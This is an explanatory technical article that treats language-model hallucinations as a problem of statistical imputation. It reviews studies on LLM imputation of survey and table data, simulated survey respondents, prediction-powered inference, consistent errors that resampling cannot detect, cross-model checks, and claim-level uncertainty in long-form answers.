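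There is little direct evidence for this effect. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may be why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the martingale condition less well than the largest GPT-3 model on coin tosses, but the models also differ in other ways. Kim and colleagues' results show how narrow an instruction-tuned model's answers can be. Asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B answered 61% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, but its average penalty (the negative log of the probability it gave to the right option) was 5.49, compared with 1.39 for spreading the probability equally over four options. When the model was wrong, it must often have given the right option almost no probability. Kim and colleagues did not test the model without instruction tuning, so we can't tell from their results how much of this came from post-training.

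### Would sampling from donors help?

Van Buuren blames another part of the model for overconfidence. A language model first computes a score z for every possible next word, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Van Buuren suggests that this step concentrates probability on the most likely answer even when the prompt contains little information. The proposed alternative borrows from predictive mean matching, which fills in missing values with values from similar cases, called donors. If asked for a stranger's eye colour, the model would draw from the colours found in the population. If also told the person's hair colour, it would draw from a smaller pool of similar people, and its answers would vary less.

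The diagnosis is doubtful because softmax only normalises the scores and can produce any set of probabilities above zero. Scores of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and equal scores for 365 dates give each date a probability of 1/365. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong date, training produced scores that were too far apart before softmax was applied.

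The eye-colour example also doesn't need donors. A model whose probabilities matched the population's eye colours would produce the same draws by ordinary sampling at temperature 1. If its probabilities don't match, the donors have to come from elsewhere, because a language model does not store a table of people to pick from. A system could search a real database for similar cases and draw from those. For an unknown birthday it would draw other people's birthdays, which would correctly spread the answers across the year. But the result would depend on which cases the system counted as similar, and donor sampling does not make draws proper by itself, as Gaffert and colleagues' review of software showed. Van Buuren did not test the proposal. A fair test would need questions whose correct spread is known, such as eye colours in a population with published frequencies.

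## How well do language models impute missing survey and table data?

Surveys allow a direct test, because researchers can hide answers that people gave and have a language model fill them in. This is literally imputation, since the filled-in answers go into a dataset that someone analyses. Researchers can then measure the coverage of the resulting intervals.

*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with more than 5 million imputed answers. Most earlier studies scored language models on how often they guessed a person's answer correctly, and many left the standard statistical methods out of the comparison.

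### Hiding half the answers

The main comparison used 140 questions from the American Trends Panel, which the Pew Research Center runs. Holtdirk and colleagues picked questions on which ignoring the missing answers could do the most damage. For each question, they:

1. Drew 500 people who had answered it.
2. Deleted half the answers, either completely at random, or depending on the person's political ideology (missing at random), or depending on the answer itself (missing not at random).
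3. Filled each gap five times.
4. Estimated how strongly ideology varies with the answer, which is a regression coefficient, and pooled the five estimates with Rubin's rules.
5. Checked whether the 95% interval contained the coefficient for everyone who had answered the question.

The standard method in the comparison was MICE (multivariate imputation by chained equations) with predictive mean matching. It drew new regression parameters for each completed dataset, then filled each gap with the answer of one of the five people whose predicted answers were closest to the prediction for the missing one. It was the only method tested that drew its parameters, which proper imputation requires.

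The language models received each person's demographic details and ideology, and in some conditions also the full records of the 10 or 100 most similar people. Each model output a probability for every possible answer, and software drew the imputed answers from those probabilities. The table shows coverage for two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained for tables rather than text.

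| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop people with a missing answer | 96% | 91% | 89% |
| MICE with predictive mean matching | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| TabPFN | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 examples | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 76% | 65% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no examples | 64% | 60% | 68% |

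With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b produced estimates about as close to the truth as those from MICE, but its intervals were 16% to 27% narrower and missed the true value more often. Even dropping the incomplete cases gave slightly better coverage than the best language model under all three mechanisms.

When answers were missing not at random, gpt-oss-120b did no better than MICE, although a language model might be expected to do best in this case because it has information about public opinion that the remaining answers lack. Coverage for MICE fell from 96% to 88% when the missingness depended on the answer. Without examples, the model's coverage stayed about the same because it never saw the skewed data, which hints at an advantage, but it was below 80%. With examples, the model only matched MICE. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that nobody can check the model's outside knowledge from the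 data. They suggest using it for what-if analyses of how the missing answers might differ, rather than for the main estimate.

Coverage also differed widely between topics, which the averages don't show. MICE had at least 86% coverage on each of the 14 surveys that supplied the questions, but coverage fell to 76% for gpt-oss-120b and 50% for Qwen. Both language models did worst on surveys about race and about gender and leadership. MICE took a few seconds to impute one question, mostly on a laptop, while gpt-oss-120b took about 15 minutes on data-centre chips.

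### Accuracy is a poor guide

These experiments support Van Buuren's warning that imputation is not prediction. The clearest evidence comes from TabPFN, for which Holtdirk and colleagues tried several ways of turning the same predicted probabilities into answers. On the ten questions they used for tuning, filling every gap with the most likely answer gave 42% coverage, drawing from the probabilities at temperature 1 gave 90%, and flattening them to temperature 1.5 gave 66%. If the probabilities are accurate, the most likely answer is most often right, so choosing the setting by accuracy would mean choosing the one with 42% coverage.

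Among the methods compared, a version of MICE that uses decision trees had the best macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each answer option equal weight, when answers were missing completely at random or missing at random. But its coverage was only 80% and 85%, respectively.

Holtdirk and colleagues also tried 84 ways of prompting Qwen3-30B-A3B, varying the examples and the form of the reply. They ranked the 84 by accuracy and by the quality of the final estimates. The two rankings correlated at 0.32 at most, whereas rankings by estimate quality on separate halves of the data correlated at 0.58 to 0.69. With an even smaller model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy was a reasonable guide to estimate quality, so the mismatch depends on the model and on how it replies.

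Comparing the overall distribution of imputed answers with the true one is a better check than accuracy, but it failed when answers were missing not at random. In that case, the language models given no examples matched the true distribution best but had some of the worst coverage. A model can get the right number of people in favour of a policy while assigning that view to the wrong people, and the regression coefficient depends on who holds the view.

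### Bias rather than too little variance

Low coverage can mean that the intervals are too narrow or that they are centered on the wrong value. Holtdirk and colleagues expected intervals that were too narrow, because they classify draws from a language model as improper.

To check, they repeated the whole procedure 100 times for each of two questions with Qwen3-30B-A3B. One was about how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top executive job. With 100 examples and answers missing completely at random, the estimated coefficient had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across repetitions. The intervals extended about 0.10 either side of the estimate, which is the right width for that much variation. But the estimates were 0.141 too low on average, and only 19% of the intervals contained the true value. With that bias, the intervals would have to be more than twice as wide to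 reach 95% coverage.

The language model caused most of this bias. Filling each gap with the most common answer among the ten most similar people gave a bias of 0.018. Even choosing uniformly at random among the answer options gave 0.085.

The other question asked how often people come across videos or images altered to mislead the public. The bias was 0.047 and coverage was 96%. The intervals were wider than the variation between repetitions required, possibly because the model applies the same assumptions to every sample, which makes its estimates vary less. When those assumptions are wrong, they push every estimate in the same direction.

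The estimate for the ambition question was wrong even though the spread was there. So a filled-in value can mislead for reasons other than missing spread, and restoring the spread with repeated draws is not always enough. As with the lost weights that belonged to heavier people, more draws would not have helped, and proper draws would have helped only if they had made the intervals much wider.

The evidence for this is limited. Holtdirk and colleagues chose the two questions from opposite extremes of the model's performance, and they did not repeat the check with gpt-oss-120b. They drew only one sample per question in the main comparison, so gpt-oss-120b's narrower intervals could reflect either useful knowledge or missing uncertainty.

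### Tables the model may already know

Language models did much better in a study that scored them on prediction error. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, compared five language models with six other methods on 29 datasets, deleting 5%, 10% or 20% of the values. Twenty were public datasets that Gemini had suggested when asked for examples. The other nine were synthetic, so no model could have seen them in training.

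The table gives the average error as a fraction of each variable's range. The figures for public data are with 20% of values missing, and those for synthetic data are averages over all three missing-data rates.

| Data and mechanism | MICE | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, completely at random | 0.292 | 0.185 | 0.188 |
| Public, at random | 0.298 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
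| Public, not at random | 0.475 | 0.308 | 0.345 |
| Synthetic, completely at random | 0.169 | 0.208 | 0.225 |
| Synthetic, at random | 0.160 | 0.239 | 0.257 |
| Synthetic, not at random | 0.429 | 0.422 | 0.433 |

On public data, the two language models clearly outperformed the other methods. On synthetic data they did worse than MICE, except when values were missing not at random, where all the methods did about equally badly. Mangussi and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models learned in training. Datasets such as Iris, a table of flower measurements, appear all over the internet. If a model has memorised the table, it can recall the deleted value instead of inferring it, so a good score is weak evidence of how well it would fill in a hospital's private records.

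Another possible explanation, besides memorised rows, is that the columns of a medical dataset have meaningful names. A model that knows roughly how age relates to blood pressure can use that knowledge on a table it has never seen, but it cannot do this with synthetic columns. Holtdirk and colleagues' results do not show which explanation is correct. Coverage for gpt-oss-120b was 78% on both a 2021 German election survey, from before its training data ended, and a 2025 one, from after. It was at least 90% on a US health survey that also came after the training data ended.

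The scoring also limits what these results can show. Mangussi and colleagues filled each gap once, at a temperature of 0.1, and did not measure coverage. They scored imputation quality only by prediction error, which Näf found favours the wrong methods. Their measure of hallucination was how often a model failed to return a valid table, so it would not count a plausible invented number in the right cell. GPT-4.1 Nano failed to return a valid table in 15% of cases, and Gemini and Claude never failed.

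### Simulated respondents vary too little

Some researchers and companies go further and have a language model fill in whole questionnaires. They describe a person in the prompt, for example by age, country and education, and ask the model to answer as that person would. In imputation terms, every answer is missing and only the description is observed.

The main weakness of simulated survey answers is that they vary too little. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues found that the average simulated answers were fairly close to those of real Americans, but the spread was smaller. Hou and Wang report in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) that 48% of the regression coefficients Bisbee and colleagues estimated from the simulated data differed significantly from those based on real answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas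 for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists several later studies that also found too little variety.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 31 facts about each of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, then compared the models' answers to 15 questions with that person's own. The variance of the simulated answers averaged 87% of the human variance for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5-mini.

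The more serious problem is that the models' answers depended too heavily on the 31 facts in each profile. These facts explained 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, but only 19% in real people's. Real people with the same profile therefore disagree far more often than simulated ones. This resembles regression imputation and can likewise exaggerate differences between groups. On six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers varied more than people's did because they depended so heavily on the profile. GPT-5-mini's answers about interest in politics varied less than people's, with "quite interested" given for 89% of respondents, compared with 33% of real people.

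Repeated sampling did not restore the missing variation. When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions about the same person three times, the variance between runs was only 12% of the variance among real people that the profile leaves unexplained. In the weighing study, this would be like adding noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 kg when the real standard deviation is 10 kg.

In Suchecki and Florès's study, too little variance is plainly a problem, whereas Holtdirk and colleagues' check pointed to bias. How the models replied may explain part of the difference. Suchecki and Florès had the model choose an answer, while Holtdirk and colleagues had it state probabilities and then drew from them. Hou and Wang cite Meister and colleagues (2025), who found that the distributions models stated were closer to human ones than those from repeated simulated answers. For survey imputation,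 asking a model once for probabilities may therefore produce better draws than asking it many times for an answer.

Neither approach removes bias, and with a biased model, simulating more respondents makes an interval less likely to contain the true value. Hou and Wang give an example in which 45% of people would answer yes to a question but the model generates yes 50% of the time. A 95% interval contains the true share 81% of the time with 100 simulated answers, but only 11% of the time with 1,000, because the interval is much narrower.

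### Correcting the model with real answers

If the bias were always the same, researchers could subtract it. But *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that it changes from topic to topic, so they have to measure it for each question. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a sample of real answers. The estimate of a mean is

average prediction for N people without answers + average of (real answer − prediction) for n people with answers

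The second term measures how far off the predictions are and corrects for it. If both groups are random samples from the same population, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the model is.

Suppose a language model guesses people's weights from their height and other details. The researcher has the 60 real readings and the details of another 10,000 people. The guesses average 75 kg for the 10,000, but for the 60 they are 5 kg too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 70 kg. The variance is

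Var(prediction)/N + Var(real answer − prediction)/n

If the guesses are well scaled and explain half of the readings' variance of 100, the variance of the estimated mean is 50/10,000 + 50/60 = 0.84. The standard error is then 0.92 kg, compared with 1.29 kg from the 60 readings alone.

The gain depends on having many people to predict for. If the researcher had only the 40 people whose readings were lost, the variance would be 50/40 + 50/60 = 2.08, and the standard error would be 1.44 kg, larger than if the researcher ignored the model. A later version of the method multiplies the predictions by a weight, which here would be 0.4, and reduces the standard error to 1.15 kg. In a study of dietary intake that Hou and Wang describe, the weighted correction improved precision as much as adding 14% more respondents would have, while the unweighted one reduced precision.

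The gains from language models have usually been small so far. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys, using census data on about 3 million people for the predictions. When estimating means, the best language model added the equivalent of 2.6% more respondents in one survey and 2.8% in the other. In the smaller survey, which had 3,544 respondents, that is about 100 interviews. Conventional models trained on earlier years of the same surveys added 12.2% and 7.5%. Language models are more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people.

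The correction applies to one statistic at a time. It can fix the mean without changing any of the invented answers, so someone who later uses the same file to compare two groups needs a new correction, and small groups may have too few real answers to calculate one. The people with real answers must also be representative of everyone else. If heavier people's readings were more likely to be lost, the model's average error on the 60 surviving readings would differ from its error on the other 40. Holtdirk and colleagues note that the method remains biased when data are missing not at random. The correction can't be applied to a single fabricated birthday, because there is no sample of real answers to the same question from which to measure the error.

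## What if the repeated answers agree and are wrong?

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.3, one wrong answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.1. A single draw is right 30% of the time, but the most common answer in 100 draws is right less than 0.1% of the time, because each answer's share of the draws approaches the probability the model gives it, whether or not it is right. If a wrong answer has probability 0.99, ten draws will usually all repeat it, and the entropy of the sampled answers will then be zero.

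For numerical answers, the expected squared error of the average of m draws is

bias² + V/m

where V is the variance of one draw. More draws shrink the second term, and comparing the draws gives an estimate of V. But a bias that all the draws share cancels out when we subtract one draw from another, so their spread contains no information about it. Holtdirk and colleagues found a bias of this kind in survey imputation, where the draws varied enough but centred on the wrong value.

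### Filling a gap from the wrong population

When data are missing not at random, every draw comes from the wrong distribution, for example when the 40 lost weights belonged to heavier people. Something similar could happen with facts missing from a model's training text.

Suppose someone asks how many people work at a small company that the training text never mentions. Newspapers and websites mostly report staff numbers for large companies, so the numbers in the training text are much higher than those left out. Ten draws might all fall between 150 and 250 when the company employs 12 people. The chance that a staff number is published depends on the number itself, just as the chance that the scale failed depended on the weight. If the prompt says the company is a village bakery, the model can use that information to adjust its answers, and the staff number is closer to missing at random.

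This comparison is only suggestive. A statistician can see which cells of a dataset are empty, but nobody has a list of the facts missing from a model's training text, so nobody can measure how they differ from the facts it contains. Birthdays don't fit the pattern either, because whether one gets into print depends on the person's fame rather than on the date. The proof by Kalai and colleagues assumes that whether any fact appears in the training text doesn't depend on its value, which excludes data missing not at random. Under that assumption, a calibrated model would spread its guesses across the year, and asking again would expose them. If a model keeps giving the same wrong birthday, something else must explain it.

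Some repeated errors don't fill a gap at all, because the model may have read a popular misconception many times.

### How common are consistent errors?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took the model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted an error as consistent only if the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing as that answer.

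Tan and colleagues counted consistent errors, where a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes. Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

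How often a model repeats the same wrong answer varies widely between tasks. In van Buuren's experiment, the model gave one wrong answer in all ten draws on about 10% of questions when it had no paragraph. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven datasets. Among the questions a model got wrong, the share on which all its sampled answers meant the same thing ranged from 39% for ambiguous trivia to 99% for summaries of financial texts. The 99% may be so high partly because they grouped answers by a general measure of text similarity, which could put two summaries in the same group even if they differ in one number.

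Writing out reasoning before answering seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, so the parameters were the same in both conditions. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match on all five benchmarks for both models. For the smaller model, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of maths problems. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The remaining errors are harder to detect by resampling because they are more likely to match.

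### Can detectors find them?

Tan and colleagues tested several detectors separately on consistent and inconsistent errors. The table shows each detector's AUROC averaged over four models and two datasets, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. They trained the probes (small classifiers that take a model's internal state as input) on one dataset and tested them on the other.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
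|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model that answered | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Same probe plus one on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the definition selects errors whose repeated answers agree. It scores below 0.5 because some correct answers vary, which makes them look less certain than the errors. Sebastian Farquhar, one of its developers, acknowledged this limitation in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The other detectors also got worse, which is more informative because none of them measures spread between answers.

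This weakness affects overall performance on GPT-5.4, a recent commercial model. Pawar and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 across seven datasets. A measure based on word probabilities, averaged over the same sampled answers, scored higher on every dataset (0.56 to 0.81). Word probabilities can therefore contain some information about errors even when all the sampled answers mean the same thing. But this measure indicated less uncertainty than it did for a typical correct answer on 21% to 56% of the questions where all the samples shared one wrong meaning, depending on the dataset.

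*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) supports the same conclusion for smaller models. Among answers to which instruction-tuned models gave a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for the other). The entropy of the model's final word probabilities did better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

### Answering twice

Checking for disagreement still removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version of this check on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it returns the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

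The paper reports accuracy and a score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Accuracy minus that score gives the error rate, so for Gemini 3 Pro the error rate fell from 0.71 − 0.43 = 0.28 to 0.61 − 0.52 = 0.09. The reported figures are rounded to two decimal places, so each derived error rate could be off by up to 0.01. The last column is the error rate divided by the share of questions the model answered.

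| Model | Accuracy | Score with −1 per error | Error rate (derived) | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 45% → 37% |

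The remaining errors are those where the model judged that the two answers agreed. They were about a third of the original errors for three of the models and two thirds for Claude. Claude had abstained on about a third of the questions before the check, compared with 1% to 7% for the others, so it may have skipped the questions on which its answers would have varied.

Two draws are a weak test because an answer with a probability of 0.6 has a 36% chance of appearing both times. Ten draws would expose some of the remaining errors, so the remaining error rate is roughly an upper limit on the errors that a model would repeat every time. The check also discards correct answers, so accuracy fell for all four models. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty for errors in the prompt, the check raised every model's score at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, they had the model pick the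 better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

### Rewording the question

Resampling keeps the prompt fixed, so it misses any variation that comes from how the question is worded. *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* found that on some benchmarks, including the medical test Med-HALT, more than half of the responses switched between right and wrong depending on the prompt. A follow-up, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), uses consistency across prompts to separate persistent errors from random ones.

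For multiple-choice questions, the simplest change is to reorder the options. Ding (2026) did this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 48 graduate-level science questions and three orderings, with 50 samples for each ordering. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same across all three on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Some of the agreement within one ordering therefore came from an option's position in the list.

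Other errors persist when the question is reworded. In the main part of the study, 53 people on a graduate course each wrote prompts for overlapping sets of questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for everyone who tried them. The 28% figure overstates the problem somewhat, since only two or three people tried a typical question, and Ding suspects that a few of the official answers are mistaken.

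### Asking a second model

A second model can expose an error that the first always repeats, as long as the second doesn't make it too. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, train a probe on the second model's internal state, and combine its score with that of the original probe. This raised the average score on consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped, though larger ones helped more. The method needs labelled examples and access to the models' internal states, which providers of commercial models don't usually offer.

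Comparing only the text of the answers avoids both requirements. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers differ from one another and from those of other models. On SimpleQA, adding the comparison between models raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method works best when a question has only one right answer, because otherwise models can disagree and all be right.

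Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, calculated semantic entropy over the pooled answers of several models. Among 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, the pooled entropy detected errors better than the best single member's entropy in 92% of teams, but its AUROC was only about 2% higher on average. The advantage over a typical member was larger, which matters because users often don't know in advance which model is best.

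The 9.6% overlap makes models look more independent than they are, because the larger Llama model probably answered many of those questions correctly. A stricter test is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Their preferences for certain letters would explain a match on only 38% of the 14. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

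Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10% and the errors are independent, the two models accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.7%. Choosing models from different developers lowers the correlation, but in their tests of 15 open models it made little difference to the result. With one type of probe, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

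Most of this evidence comes from true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which have few wrong answers. Two models are much less likely to invent the same birthday by chance, so agreement on a date is better evidence that it is right, unless both learned it from the same mistaken source. Models can also all fail without agreeing. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one test failed on 17 of 330 maths problems. No vote among the models could have got those problems right, but if their wrong answers differed, the disagreement would still have been a warning.

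### Looking the fact up

Retrieval corresponds to van Buuren's advice to collect more data. If the search finds a reliable record of the company's staff numbers, the model no longer has to impute them. Retrieval can correct an error that every model shares, which sampling and voting cannot. For example, Manakul and colleagues' check against Wikipedia caught errors that comparing the model's own samples had missed.

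However, facts that are missing from the training text may be hard to find elsewhere for the same reason. A company too small to appear in newspapers may not publish its staff numbers at all. Kalai and colleagues note that some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, can't be answered even with web search. A failed search can also make matters worse, because irrelevant documents can increase agreement among the answers without making them more accurate.

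### Shifting the filled-in values

When statisticians suspect that data are missing not at random and can't collect more, they use sensitivity analysis, in which they shift the imputed values and check whether the conclusion still holds.

Suppose the researcher in the weighing study wants to know whether the population's mean weight is below 75 kg. The 60 observed people average 70 kg, and the top of the 95% interval from proper imputation is 72.5 kg, so the answer seems to be yes. The researcher then adds δ kg to every imputed weight, which raises the estimated mean by 0.4δ kg and leaves the standard error unchanged. The top of the interval reaches 75 kg when δ is about 6.2, so the conclusion holds unless the people with lost readings are, on average, more than about 6.2 kg heavier than the others. The researcher can't tell from the data whether they are, but someone who knows how the scale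 fails might be able to judge.

The same method works for a number that a language model filled in. Suppose a rule applies only to companies with at least 50 employees. The ten draws for the small company are all between 150 and 250, which suggests that the rule applies. If the true number could be a fifth of the model's figure, the range becomes 30 to 50, and the conclusion no longer holds. The agreement between the draws doesn't help us judge whether a fifth is plausible, but it does help to know that the press mostly covers large companies.

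Dates and names have no natural scale to shift along, so the user has to substitute other possible answers. If the user only needs to know whether someone born in 2005 was an adult by the end of 2024, every possible birthday gives the same result, so an invented one does no harm. If the user needs the birthday itself, any substitution changes the answer, and sensitivity analysis can only confirm that the answer depends entirely on the guess.

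## Where does the comparison fail for long, open-ended answers?

A birthday is a single missing cell, so every draw from the model fills the same gap. Two drafts of a biography may fill different gaps, because one may cover the person's family and the other their career. The comparison with multiple imputation fits long answers like this less well in several ways, which can be only partially fixed.

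### Drafts fill different gaps

A statistician knows which cells of a dataset are empty before filling any of them, because the rows and columns are fixed. A language model chooses which facts to mention as it writes. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, sampled ten extra drafts for each of 900 prompts. Together, the drafts for one prompt contained about three times as many distinct claims as a single draft. Some of the extra claims give a different value for a fact in the first draft, but others concern facts that the first draft left out.

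Comparing whole drafts mixes these two kinds of difference. It also can't locate an error. *U-Space* (2026) points out that a mostly correct answer may contain one unreliable claim, and *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) calls a single score for a long response "both impractical and undesirable" for this reason.

The usual repair is to split the text into claims and treat each claim as a cell. Farquhar and colleagues did this with biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Regenerating each sentence did not work, because the new sentence was often about something else. They used a longer procedure instead:

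1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three more times, with the biography up to that point in the prompt.
4. Software computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averages it over the six questions.

The procedure set the entropy to its maximum if more than half the answers to a question were refusals such as "unknown". Otherwise, a claim would have had zero entropy when the model declined to answer every time. The procedure detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also did better overall than a version of P(True), although P(True) was slightly ahead once the system rejected more than 20% of the answers. Most of the procedure's errors came from badly targeted questions.

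A simpler method is to count how many of the other drafts support each claim. Bouchard and colleagues compared the two methods on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, using 500 biographies and 400 prompts about science and geography. The table shows the range of AUROC scores across the models for the best version of each method.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
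| Support for a claim in other drafts | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Network linking claims to drafts | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Questions about a claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best method for whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Counting support did about as well as the more complicated network method, and five extra drafts were usually enough. For a response with 25 claims, counting takes about 11 extra generations, while asking one question per claim and sampling six answers to each takes about 176.

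Bouchard and colleagues use the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" to explain why questions gave poor results. The natural question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so different answers can all be right. Asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away. The sentence listing all five professions works better, because the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. A cell needs one correct value, and splitting a text as finely as possible can produce cells with several. Farquhar and colleagues split their biographies into larger claims, which may be why questions worked better for them.

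When we count how many drafts support a claim, we have to decide how to treat drafts that don't mention it. Suppose one draft of a biography gives the person's birthplace as Leeds. Of ten other drafts, four also give Leeds, one gives York and five give no birthplace. The support for Leeds is 4/10 = 0.4 if we count those five as disagreeing, 4/5 = 0.8 if we leave them out, and 9/10 = 0.9 if we count them as agreeing. This problem doesn't arise in multiple imputation, because every completed dataset has a value in every cell.

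Bouchard and colleagues tried versions of all three, and counting silence against the claim worked best for every model on both sets of prompts. Perhaps models mention a fact more often when they have good information about it. If so, silence is useful evidence, but the count no longer measures only the spread of values for one cell, and a true but minor detail can get a low score. The scores were also poorly calibrated. The average gap between score and accuracy was rarely below 0.1, so support of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of being right. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains a model to state a calibrated confidence for each claim.

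### Texts cannot be averaged

Rubin's rules average the estimates from the completed datasets, not the datasets themselves. Someone who asks for a biography wants the text, so there is no estimate to average across drafts. The user could combine the drafts into one or choose one of them.

To combine several drafts, a system can drop the claims with little support and have a language model rewrite the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues did this with biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, dropping the least-supported half of the claims raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. For every 100 claims in the original, this removes about 23 false ones and 27 true ones. The gain in accuracy comes mainly from shortening the text, though a version that starts from the claims in all the drafts can also add facts that the first draft left out.

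Bouchard and colleagues warn that the rewritten text looks more confident and hides the uncertainty that led to the cuts. The five or so false claims that remain in every 50 look the same as the true ones. The user again has a single completed dataset, better than the previous one but still with no record of what was filled in. Bouchard and colleagues' software therefore also reports the original response and the score of every claim.

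Choosing one draft avoids the rewriting step, which could introduce new errors. A system could average the support for each draft's claims and return the draft with the highest average. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests on biographies, this average correlated at 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of a response's claims that were true. On science and geography, the correlations for the best methods were only 0.37 to 0.62. Scoring responses by their least-supported claim instead was less accurate.

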